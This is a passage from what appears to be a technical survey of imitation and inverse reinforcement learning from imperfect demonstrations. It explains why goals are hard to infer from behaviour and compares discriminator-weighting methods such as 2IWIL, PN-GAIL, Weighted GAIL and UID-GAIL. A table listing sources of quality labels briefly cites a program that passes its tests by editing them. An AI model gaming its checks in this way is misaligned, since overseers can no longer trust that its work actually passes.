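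Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three middle explanations add only a few lines of code to π, so they are about as short as possible. The last explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so we can't tell a goal from its opposite by preferring short programs.

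The argument has two weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, but that term has no agreed definition. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the three middle ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, for example how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on this second argument.

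All five explanations predict the same text, so a system needs to choose between them only if it should do better than the writer, not just reproduce what they write. A discriminator reward comes closest to the third explanation. It favours whatever the demonstrators do more often than the policy, so "definately" counts as part of the goal.

### Assuming something about how people err

People routinely infer each other's goals, so they must use assumptions beyond simplicity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses the deadline. Hardly anyone would conclude that the student wanted to miss it, because people are known to underestimate how long their work will take.

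Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour, usually assumes a crude model of human error called noisy rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so errors are random, and those that lose more value are rarer. A higher β makes all errors rarer. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications.

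Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because the same behavior could come from someone who consistently pursues a goal or someone who consistently fails at the opposite goal. They therefore also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the observer already knows the goals in some of the tasks.

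The demonstrators were twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around small grid mazes. Some were short-sighted or overconfident, for example, and half also made random errors. After inferring which squares an agent wanted to reach or avoid, the researchers planned the best route for those inferred goals and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
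|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, without either assumption | 2.6% |

The last method inferred almost useless goals but was better at predicting the agents' moves. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72% of a perfectly planning agent's moves, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-optimal start. Predicting a demonstrator accurately is therefore no evidence that a system has separated the demonstrator's goals from their errors.

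Learning the planner also lowered the reward. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact planning formula earned 98% of the maximum, while the networks that learned the planner earned 87–89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases from data. Their conclusion was about the networks of 2019, but a further assumption is needed whichever network is used.

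*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a person who is still learning the task, as a new robot operator would be. It proves that some methods are guaranteed to infer the person's goals if the person improves in one of two precisely defined ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

### When errors reveal the goal

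If an observer knows how a person errs, the errors can reveal more about the person's goal than perfect behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged normally otherwise. With four possible preferences, an observer could learn at most log 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information. The observer learned 0.70 nats from the short-sighted driver's behaviour and 0.004 from the far-sighted driver's.

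Random slips can be informative for a similar reason. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks the better of two options 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. A perfect chooser picks it every time in both cases, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, noisy behaviour reveals the goal completely while perfect behaviour reveals nothing about it.

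This benefit depends on modelling the errors correctly. In the same simulations, observers who assumed noisy rationality when the person had a systematic bias sometimes ended up further from the truth than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better. The simulations involved no real people, because researchers can't check inferred goals against a real person's true goals.

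### How much harm a wrong model does

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), ten people played a game in which they tried to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumes the players are skilled will therefore tend to misjudge where the pad is. The researchers cloned a single policy from all ten players' recordings and gave the observer a model that mixed this policy with near-perfect piloting. The more of the human policy the model contained, the more accurately the observer inferred the pad's position.

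They also proved a general bound. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward, then

average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour),

so a small error in the model of the person causes at most a proportionally small error in the reward. The constant c comes from a condition on how behaviour changes with the reward. Roughly, raising the value of chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Without this condition, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan show that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward, although their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

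Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They point out that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as a very small reward and its negative do. When they measured error by how differently two rewards rank policies, they found that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor γ, or an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour, can lead to a badly wrong reward. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling some out in advance might help. But the more optimistic bound assumes that a single reward fits the data best, so it does not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

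Skalse and Abate also note that, under noisy rationality, a wrong guess about how often people slip changes the scale of the inferred reward but not its ranking of policies, because doubling β and halving all the rewards gives the same behaviour. Systematic errors can change the ranking. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases of this kind, the robot becomes more confident in the opposite of the true goal.

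### Where the label "good" can come from

Most discriminators contain no model of human error, though AIRL, which aims to recover a reward function, relies on noisy rationality. A classifier can find structure in the demonstrations without such a model. Suppose it finds two ways of handling the robot arm, and operator A uses the first in 90% of steps while operator B uses it in 20%. A is the more skilled operator if the first way is better, and B is if the second is better, but the recordings are identical in both cases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with synthetic demonstrators. The classifier could separate good actions from bad ones but label the two groups the wrong way round, and a single answer from an expert was enough to correct the labels.

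The information that makes one group "good" has to come from somewhere else, and every source has its own assumption:

| Source | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Mistakes are rarer than good actions | Most demonstrators share a bad habit |
| Quality labels | The person labelling can recognise good work | An answer is fluent but subtly wrong |
| Differences between demonstrators | People share a goal and err in different ways | Everyone errs in the same direction |
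| Rankings | The better sample usually wins the comparison | Judges prefer longer answers whatever their content |
| Verifier | The check covers everything that matters | A program passes its tests by editing them |

Using frequency to identify mistakes requires no extra data, but it can discard a skilled operator's rare technique along with the rare slips. The mode-seeking reverse divergence has the same drawback.

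Comparing demonstrators does not by itself show which habits are mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model each person as pursuing a shared true reward plus a personal deviation, with their own level of randomness. Suppose three operators behave as if pausing before a grasp were worth 3, 4 and 5 points. The true value could be 4, with deviations of −1, 0 and +1. It could also be 0, with deviations of 3, 4 and 5, if pausing is a bad habit that all three learned from the same instructor. The model fits the recordings equally well either way, because only the sum of the true reward and the deviation affects behaviour. Assuming that the deviations average zero would give a true value of 4, but it would also make every shared habit part of the goal.

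### A mistake for one purpose and not for another

Even if we knew exactly what the demonstrators wanted, we still wouldn't know what a system trained on their behaviour should do. In chess, for example, a strong engine can reliably identify bad moves, but some researchers train models to make them.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a chess model built to predict the moves people play rather than the best ones. Its nine versions each learned from Lichess games in one 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1900, and each was most accurate for players near its own band. Weakening a normal engine didn't have this effect, and it doesn't reproduce the patterns in human errors. Of 15 versions of the engine Stockfish that looked different numbers of moves ahead, the stronger ones were better at predicting human moves at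 almost every level, including those of weak players.

Maia-2, a later version, takes the player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at a low rating setting and plays the engine's best move at higher ones. It counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. In these positions, the same trained model can make the human mistake or avoid it, depending on the rating of the player it is set to imitate.

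The training data can also determine whether a model imitates people or plays well. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design for both purposes. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves. Trained on games that an engine played against itself, it made Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest engines, more than 100 rating points stronger. Maia-3 should learn to predict the blunders in human games, which Leela should never play.

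None of these chess models learned from a discriminator, but the same distinction applies to a discriminator's reward. A simulated opponent should blunder exactly as often as people of its rating do, but rewarding a chess coach for recommending blunders at that rate is harmful. Similarly, the simulated drivers used to test a self-driving car should brake too late as often as real drivers do, while the car itself should brake in time. If the policies for the simulated drivers and the car both start out braking late less often than people do, a discriminator trained on recordings of human drivers will push both to brake late more often.

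## Weighting demonstrations by estimated quality

A developer who wants a chess coach that doesn't recommend blunders could delete the blunders from the human games before training the discriminator. A less drastic option is to keep every demonstration but give the poor ones less weight. This still requires a way to recognise poor demonstrations, and weighting methods differ mainly in how they recognise them.

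### What a weight changes

Give each demonstrated sample x a weight w(x), scaled so that the weights average 1 over the demonstrations. The discriminator's loss becomes

L(D) = −E_demo[w(x) log D(x)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(x))],

and the best discriminator is

D*(x) = w(x)ρ_E(x) / (w(x)ρ_E(x) + ρ_π(x)).

This is the earlier formula with wρ_E in place of ρ_E, so the policy now stops gaining when it matches the reweighted demonstrations rather than the original ones.

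In the earlier example of the careful and hasty writers, suppose a labeller knows the probability r that an answer of each kind came from the careful writer. Each writer supplies half the answers, so r averages 0.5 and an answer's weight is r/0.5.

| Kind of answer | r | Weight | Reweighted frequency | Policy at start | D* unweighted | D* weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no typo | 0.75 | 1.50 | 93.1% | 89.1% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
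| Right, with typo | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Wrong, no typo | 0.14 | 0.27 | 4.9% | 9.9% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, with typo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The reweighted frequencies exactly match the careful writer's. After training, 95% of the policy's answers would now be correct instead of 72.5%, and 2% would contain typos instead of 20%. The policy would still pick up typos from the careful writer, since 2% is twice its starting rate.

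The result depends on what the labeller looks for. If r is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, right answers with a typo make up 14.4% of the reweighted data, and their D* rises from 0.92 to 0.94. The policy would end up always giving the right answer, but one answer in seven would contain a typo.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, 1,000 answers weighted as in the table count as about 707 unweighted ones.

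*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026), a study of behavioural cloning from demonstrations that include errors, notes that a weight can apply to a single state-action pair, a segment of a recording or a whole trajectory. Pair-level weights suit slips such as a fumbled grasp, because the robot can still learn from the rest of a good recording. Other methods estimate one number for each demonstrator.

### Confidence labels on part of the data

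Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that the demonstrations mix an optimal policy's behaviour with that of poorer ones. A labeller gives some of the pairs a confidence r, the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. One way to get such a number is to ask several people whether a pair is optimal and use the proportion who say yes. Their first method, 2IWIL, then works in two stages:

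1. Train a classifier on the labelled and unlabelled pairs together, and use it to predict r for the unlabelled ones.
2. Run GAIL with the weight w = r/η, where η is the average confidence and so estimates the share of optimal pairs.

By Bayes' rule, the optimal policy's frequencies are rρ_E/η, so correct confidences would recover that policy exactly. But errors in the first stage carry over into the second.

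Their other method, IC-GAIL, skips the prediction. It leaves the demonstrations alone and mixes poor behaviour into the policy's side of the comparison. The discriminator has to separate the demonstrations, ηρ_opt + (1 − η)ρ_poor, from the mixture ηρ_π + (1 − η)ρ_poor, and the two are equal only if the policy is optimal. Nobody has a separate collection of poor pairs, so the labelled pairs stand in for it, each with weight 1 − r. The discriminator raises

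E_demo[log D] + η E_policy[log(1 − D)] + E_labelled[(1 − r) log(1 − D)].

In the experiments, two partly trained policies supplied the poor demonstrations, and a fully trained policy supplied the remaining third. A classifier simulated the labeller, supplying confidences for 20% of the pairs. On five simulated movement tasks, both methods beat unweighted GAIL, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four of them. The gain was smaller on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Wu and colleagues suspect that the labels there contained too little information, because GAIL trained on the weighted labelled pairs alone reached only 0.2, compared with at least 0.4 on the other tasks. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal policy.

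When good demonstrations are scarce (a small η), the policy's output hardly affects IC-GAIL's discriminator, and the reward becomes nearly constant. The researchers therefore gave the policy's output a share of 0.7 in the mixture, although η was about 0.33. A policy that matched this altered target exactly would behave optimally in only about 48% of its state-action pairs (0.33/0.7). The trained policy did much better in practice, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works.

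Adding random noise to the confidences, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, did little harm on the one task tested. Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, but consistent errors, such as a human labeller regularly mistaking speed for skill, do not.

### A pull towards common actions

According to *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 2IWIL can reward a poor action just because it is common. Suppose that in some state a poor action has a confidence of 0.2 and a better one has a confidence of 0.8, but the demonstrators take the poor action five times as often. The poor action's total weight in the loss is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the better one, so the poor action earns more reward.

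Whether this is a fault depends on what the confidence means. If 0.2 is the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy, then Bayes' rule implies that the optimal policy takes this action more often than the other, and 2IWIL should reward it. The example shows a bias only if the confidence is a score for quality. But many people would probably label pairs by quality, and Liu and colleagues did so in tests on two tasks, where they set the confidences from the true task reward.

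Their method, PN-GAIL, also counts each demonstration as a negative example to the extent that it is probably poor. The discriminator raises

E_demo[r log D + (1 − r) log(1 − D)] + E_policy[log(1 − D)],

which gives D* = rρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). D* can't exceed r, however common the pair is, so the reward −log(1 − D) can't exceed 0.22 for a confidence of 0.2 or 1.61 for a confidence of 0.8.

If these are the only two actions and the policy starts by taking them equally often, 2IWIL gives the poor action a reward of 0.75 and the better one 0.64, while PN-GAIL gives them 0.13 and 0.22. With an ideal discriminator, refitted as the policy changes, the policy would end up taking the poor action 56% of the time under 2IWIL and 28% under PN-GAIL. If the confidences were true probabilities, however, the optimal policy would take the poor action 56% of the time, and PN-GAIL's rate would be too low.

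The paper also corrects the loss used to train 2IWIL's classifier. With 20% of the pairs labelled, the original loss can keep falling as the classifier's prediction for a labelled pair approaches certainty, even if the label is only slightly above 0.2. A balanced version of the loss cut the average error in predicted confidence from 0.21 to 0.06 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.13 to 0.01 on Walker2d.

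Partly trained policies again supplied the poor demonstrations. On Pendulum, where these made up four-fifths of the data, PN-GAIL's average return was 68% of the way from a random policy's return to the optimal policy's. Its results there got worse as the share of good demonstrations fell from 40% to 10%. On Ant, with ten poor demonstrations for each good one, PN-GAIL got 70% of the way, while 2IWIL and IC-GAIL ended up close to plain GAIL.

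PN-GAIL seemed to need few labels. On Ant, performance fell only slightly as Liu and colleagues reduced the labelled share of the 600 pairs from 20% to 1%, or six pairs. A fully trained policy and a partly trained one may be easy to tell apart from so few examples, but six labels are unlikely to be enough for a group of human operators with different strengths.

### Weights from the discriminator itself

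Weighted GAIL, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, does without labels. It computes the weight from the discriminator and the policy:

w(s, a) = [ D(s, a)/(1 − D(s, a)) · π(a | s) ]^(1/(1+β)).

For an ideal discriminator, and where the policy and the demonstrators visit the same states equally often, the product in brackets is the reweighted frequency with which the demonstrators take action a. The derivation assumes that demonstrators take better actions more often, so it uses frequency to estimate quality. A larger value of the constant β makes the weights more equal.

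Training starts with all demonstration weights at 1, then alternates between updating these weights and updating the discriminator and policy. The weight updates stop early because the discriminator is closest to ideal while it can still easily tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations.

In the main tests, half the demonstrations came from a fully trained policy and half from an early version of it. The table shows how far the simulated robots travelled:

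| Task | GAIL | 2IWIL | Weighted GAIL | Fully trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 113.6 | 130.1 | 182.0 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 85.3 | 85.9 | 190.2 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | 10.8 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 11.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

2IWIL had only coarse labels here, because every pair from a given policy received the same confidence. In another test on Ant, with equal numbers of demonstrations from three versions of the policy, the average weights were 0.007 for the worst version, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the best. The best third of the data therefore received 80% of the total weight. But when at most 12.5% of the demonstrations were optimal, both GAIL and Weighted GAIL failed.

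The assumption about frequency has a drawback that these tests couldn't show. If the discriminator stays ideal, the weights settle at π_E(a | s)^(1/β), and the policy's target exaggerates the demonstrators' behaviour, making common actions more common and rare ones rarer. Wang and colleagues similarly compare the target to a less random version of the demonstrators' policy. The exaggeration removes rare slips, but it can also lengthen pauses. For the operator who paused before reaching for a door handle, "do nothing" made up 10 of the 11 recorded actions. With β = 1, the target does nothing 100 times out of 101, so the average pause grows from 10 steps to 100.

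*Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) presents SAIL, a method that selects demonstrations during training. It uses a critic, a variant of the discriminator that outputs a score from 0 to 5 instead of a probability. SAIL trains on all demonstrations for about the first 10% of the run, then keeps only those that score above the median of the current batch. This threshold falls as training continues, until it excludes only a few outliers. A softer version weights each demonstration by 1/(1 + e^(K − score)), where K is the threshold, instead of keeping or dropping it.

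The soft version of SAIL earned a total reward of 4,035 on HalfCheetah, a running robot with two legs, using demonstrations from four partly trained policies. The same method without weights earned 462, and 2IWIL earned 870. On Swimmer, where the demonstrations were better, SAIL did slightly worse than plain GAIL.

### When the discriminator has learned a cue

Weighted GAIL and SAIL estimate the quality of demonstrations using the discriminator trained on them, which may have learned irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the robot's own data. Suppose 20% of the demonstration images show evening light, which appears in only 2% of the robot's images, and nothing else differs. The ratio D/(1 − D) is then 10 for evening images and 0.82 for daytime ones. The policy's actions don't depend on the light, so the factor π(a | s) doesn't correct this.

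With β = 1, Weighted GAIL's formula gives an evening image 3.5 times the weight of a daytime one, which raises the evening images' share of the total weight from 20% to 47%. Refitting the discriminator on the reweighted data makes evening light an even stronger sign of a demonstration, so the next weights raise the share to 62%, and it eventually levels off at 75%. SAIL would also favour the evening images. If the critic scored them highest, they would make up 40% of the half that SAIL keeps at first.

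The weighting would look like a success if the evening operator were the most skilled, but if that operator were the clumsiest, the policy would learn mainly from the worst demonstrations. Stopping the weight updates early limits the feedback but leaves in place whatever error is already in the weights.

The Weighted GAIL and SAIL experiments couldn't reveal this problem. In each task, all the demonstrations came from versions of one policy in one simulator, so they differed mainly in quality.

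### Relying on a good majority

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, replace labels with the assumption that more than half of the demonstrations are good. Their method, RIL-Co, relies on a symmetric loss, meaning a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every score z. This is true of 1/(1 + e^z) but not of cross-entropy. With a symmetric loss, giving a sample the wrong label changes its loss from ℓ(z) to a constant minus ℓ(z). Wrong labels therefore weaken the training signal without changing which classifier is best, as long as they don't outweigh the right ones.

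RIL-Co's classifier compares all the demonstrations, a share η of which are good, with a half-and-half mixture of policy output and demonstrations that look poor. Suppose a share κ of the policy's output is as good as the good demonstrations, and the rest is like the poor ones. If the selection of poor demonstrations is accurate, the loss on this muddled data equals

(η − κ/2) × (loss for separating good from poor) + a constant.

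At η = 0.6, the factor in front falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the policy improves, but it stays positive, so the classifier still learns to prefer good demonstrations. At η = 0.4, the factor reaches zero when 80% of the policy's output is good. Beyond that point, the classifier would learn to prefer the poor demonstrations.

Weighting also requires a way to pick out demonstrations that look poor. A classifier that learns from its own picks tends to become more confident in its mistakes. RIL-Co therefore splits the demonstrations into two halves, trains a classifier on each, and has each classifier pick out poor samples for the other to learn from. This helps when only one classifier makes a mistake. But evening light would appear in both halves, so both classifiers would probably make the same mistake.

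In their main experiments, Tangkaratt and colleagues mixed 10,000 pairs from the best version of a policy with up to 7,500 poor pairs from five less-trained versions. RIL-Co did best on four simulated tasks when poor pairs made up between 20% and 43% of the data. GAIL tended to do better when there were no poor pairs, perhaps because RIL-Co still treated some good demonstrations as poor.

The kind of poor demonstration also mattered. VILD, which models poor demonstrations as good actions plus random noise, did badly when 10% of the data came from partly trained policies. When the researchers instead made the poor demonstrations for Ant by adding such noise to good actions, VILD did well, and RIL-Co eventually matched it. Success with added noise is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle habits, which are regular rather than random.

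### Demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture

Positive-unlabelled learning is a way to train a classifier when only one of the two classes has labels. Suppose a developer has a small set of trusted demonstrations and a large unsorted set, of which a share η is good. The loss on the unsorted set is a weighted average of the losses on its good and poor parts, so subtraction gives the poor part:

(1 − η) E_poor[−log(1 − D)] = E_unsorted[−log(1 − D)] − η E_trusted[−log(1 − D)].

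The discriminator can then learn to separate good demonstrations from poor ones even though nobody has labelled any as poor. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use such a discriminator to weight the data for behavioural cloning. Each unsorted state-action pair gets the weight 1/(1 − D), with D kept between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights range from 1.1 to 10. Because this discriminator compares demonstrations only with other demonstrations, differences between people and robots can't skew the weights. But differences between the trusted demonstrations and the rest can still skew them, for example if all the trusted ones were recorded in daylight.

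Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, need no trusted set. In their method, UID-GAIL, the policy's own output serves as the labelled class. They assume that a share α of the demonstrations resembles what the policy currently does. Early in training the policy is bad, so those should be the poor demonstrations. The discriminator raises

E_demo[log D] − α E_policy[log D] + α E_policy[log(1 − D)],

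with a limit that stops the first two terms from adding up to more than zero. The second term cancels the credit for demonstrations that look like the policy's output, and the reward then favours the others.

PUGAIL applies the same idea in reverse, treating the policy's output as the unlabelled mixture while still treating all the demonstrations as good. It did well on the human recordings that Orsini and colleagues studied, but in the UID-GAIL experiments it did about as well as GAIL or worse.

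The table shows total rewards for UID-GAIL with two kinds of poor demonstration:

| Task | Poor demonstrations from | GAIL | UID-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Partly trained policies | 1,348 | 1,709 |
| HalfCheetah | Partly trained policies | 2,282 | 2,569 |
| Walker2d | Partly trained policies | 2,180 | 2,359 |
| Ant | Added noise | 2,039 | 2,490 |
| HalfCheetah | Added noise | 3,124 | 3,582 |
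| Walker2d | Added noise | 2,656 | 3,364 |

Two of the six differences were not statistically significant. In a separate test on Ant, Weighted GAIL did best when half the demonstrations were optimal, but it did no better than GAIL when fewer than a quarter were, while UID-GAIL still outperformed GAIL. A cloning method that weights each action by its probability under an earlier cloned policy also did worse than ordinary cloning when the optimal share fell below a quarter. Pan and colleagues likewise list Weighted GAIL and RIL-Co, but not UID-GAIL or IC-GAIL, among the methods that need mostly good demonstrations.

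UID-GAIL was also tested on ten human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm task, fitting nuts onto pegs. Only three of the demonstrations were optimal by the task's reward. UID-GAIL performed best of the five methods compared. Ten demonstrations of one task are limited evidence, but the experiments on 2IWIL, IC-GAIL, PN-GAIL, Weighted GAIL, SAIL and RIL-Co used no human demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues prove that their method reaches equilibrium only when the policy matches all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. They expect the policy to imitate the good demonstrations first and the others gradually, so the policy's performance may depend heavily on when training stops.

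The assumption that the policy starts out bad can also fail, as it would for a language model that can already do the task. Wherever the demonstrations show a sample at least α times as often as the policy does, the ideal discriminator is

D*(x) = 1 − αρ_π(x)/ρ_E(x),

which still depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies. In the example of the two writers, the policy starts out better than their average. With α = 0.5, D* is 0.28 for a right answer without a typo and 0.99 for a wrong answer with one, so UID-GAIL would still pay most for the worst kind of answer.

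### Weighting by what the robot can do

A demonstration can also be a poor example because the learner can't physically follow it, like some of the human movements recorded for the four-legged robot of Takebayashi and colleagues. Their weight depends on e, the error that a network trained on the robot's own movements makes when it reconstructs a demonstrated one:

w = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

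A movement with an error below τ_low counts fully, and one with an error above τ_high doesn't count at all. Both thresholds are based on the errors on the demonstrations. They are relaxed during training because otherwise a movement that the robot could make but hasn't yet tried might never gain any weight.

They compared this with weights from Weighted GAIL's formula, adapted to recordings without actions. Two of the tests used a simulated point that had to reach a goal without exceeding a speed limit. In one, half the demonstrations were too fast, and in the other, three of the five demonstrated paths were. The other two tests used the human recordings and placed the object at random. The table gives success rates:

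| Test | No weights | Weighted GAIL's formula | Feasibility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, two speeds | 15% | 20% | 90% |
| Point, five paths | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Robot, in simulation | 35% | 26% | 86% |
| Physical robot | 20% | 30% | 80% |

By the end of training in the two-speed test, Weighted GAIL's formula correctly gave the impossible demonstrations a very low average weight, 0.0001, compared with 0.14 from the feasibility method. It was less successful with the possible demonstrations, which got an average weight of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.47 across 20 training runs, compared with 0.92 and 0.11 for the feasibility method. Its success rates in the robot simulation varied just as widely between runs. The feedback loop could have caused this variation by reinforcing early errors in some runs, but the experiment doesn't trace the cause.

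Feasibility weights would treat evening light in the opposite way. If the reconstruction network received camera images instead of positions and speeds, its training images would include little evening light, so it would probably reconstruct the evening demonstrations badly and give them low weights. That would keep the cue out of the reward, but it would also discard the evening operator's recordings, however skilled the operator.

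## Modelling each demonstrator's skill and style

The weighting methods above don't require a record of who made each demonstration, but this information is easy to store. With it, a developer can compare the evening operator's actions with everyone else's and try to separate what all the demonstrators do from what is specific to each one. But people differ in both skill and style, and the developer can't tell from a name which of these explains a difference.

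### Recognising people from their behaviour

Chess players have recognisable styles of play. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network on about 64 million online games by 16,181 people. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training makes the lists from one player's games more similar to each other and less similar to those from other people's games. To identify an unknown player, the researchers averaged the lists from 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest match among 2,844 candidates, using another 100 games from each.

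The closest match was the right person 86% of the time, even for players the network had never trained on. Random guessing would be right 0.04% of the time. This test left out the first moves of each game, which many players memorise. With the openings included, accuracy rose to 98%, but simply comparing the first five moves gave 93%. With 41,184 candidates and the openings left out, accuracy was 54%.

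Skill alone can't explain these results. The network correctly identified 92.6% of players rated close to 1900, although it had fewer candidates to choose from. The signature also depends on circumstances. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a player's games as White by first move (king's pawn or queen's pawn), the two sets were on average as far apart as games by different players.

A model can identify who wrote a text from much less material. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of questions and sentences that paid workers wrote for testing language models. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell from a single example which of a collection's five most productive writers, if any, had written it. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all of a writer's examples and attributes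 no others to that writer. In CommonsenseQA, the model's scores for the five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. In OpenBookQA, its score was 0.8 for the most productive writer, who supplied 24% of the examples. In MNLI, a much larger collection with 380 writers, its scores for all five were below 0.5.

These signatures affected models' accuracy on the task itself. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions by writers absent from the training data than on a random selection of questions. In both of the smaller collections, moving a few of a productive writer's questions into the training data raised accuracy on that writer's other questions by 10 to 20 points, so those questions weren't simply harder.

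Neither study trained a discriminator. Their classifiers learned from data labelled with people's names, whereas a discriminator learns only to separate all the demonstrators from the policy. The results show that human data contain personal signatures, but not that a discriminator will use them. The reward for a signature would depend on how many people contribute. Suppose one of 20 equally productive writers ends half her answers with a phrase that no other writer uses. The phrase then appears in 2.5% of the demonstrations. If the policy uses it in 0.5% of answers, D* for an answer with the phrase is 0.83, and the reward favours it. With 1,000 writers, the phrase would appear in only 0.05% of demonstrations, D* would be 0.09, and the reward would discourage it.

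### A hidden code for style

One way to handle different styles is to let the policy learn several of them without mixing them up. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, give the policy an extra input, a code c, which might take the value 1 or 2. Nobody labels the demonstrations with codes. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a code at random, run the policy, and keep the code fixed until the run ends.
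2. Update the discriminator on state-action pairs as usual, without showing it the code.
3. Update a second classifier, Q, which guesses the code from one of the policy's state-action pairs.
4. Update the policy with the discriminator reward plus a bonus proportional to log Q(c | s, a), which is higher when the policy's behaviour makes the code easy to guess.

Without the bonus, the policy could ignore the code. With D as the probability of a demonstration, the full objective is

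min over π and Q, max over D:  E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L(π, Q) − λ₂H(π),

where L(π, Q) = E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c).

H(π) measures the randomness of the policy's actions, H(c) measures the randomness of the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the two bonuses. L is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which is how much one reveals about the other. With two equally likely codes, L is 0 if Q can only guess and 0.69 if Q is always right.

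Li and colleagues tested the method in a car-racing simulator with recordings of human driving. In one task, the driver overtook another car on the left or on the right. The policy learned to overtake on a different side for each code. When the researchers applied Q to the human recordings, it assigned 81.9% of the state-action pairs to the correct side. K-means, a standard method for grouping unlabelled data, assigned 55.4% correctly, and a network trained on the correct labels assigned 90.8%. The test covered two ways of driving and did not examine whether the method could recognise different drivers or levels of skill.

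Ordinary GAIL overtook on the right and then swerved to the left. The researchers attribute this to a discriminator that receives single state-action pairs, so the policy can match most of the pairs without matching any whole run. In the example of the two travellers at the forks, a policy likewise matched the pooled data by combining half of each route.

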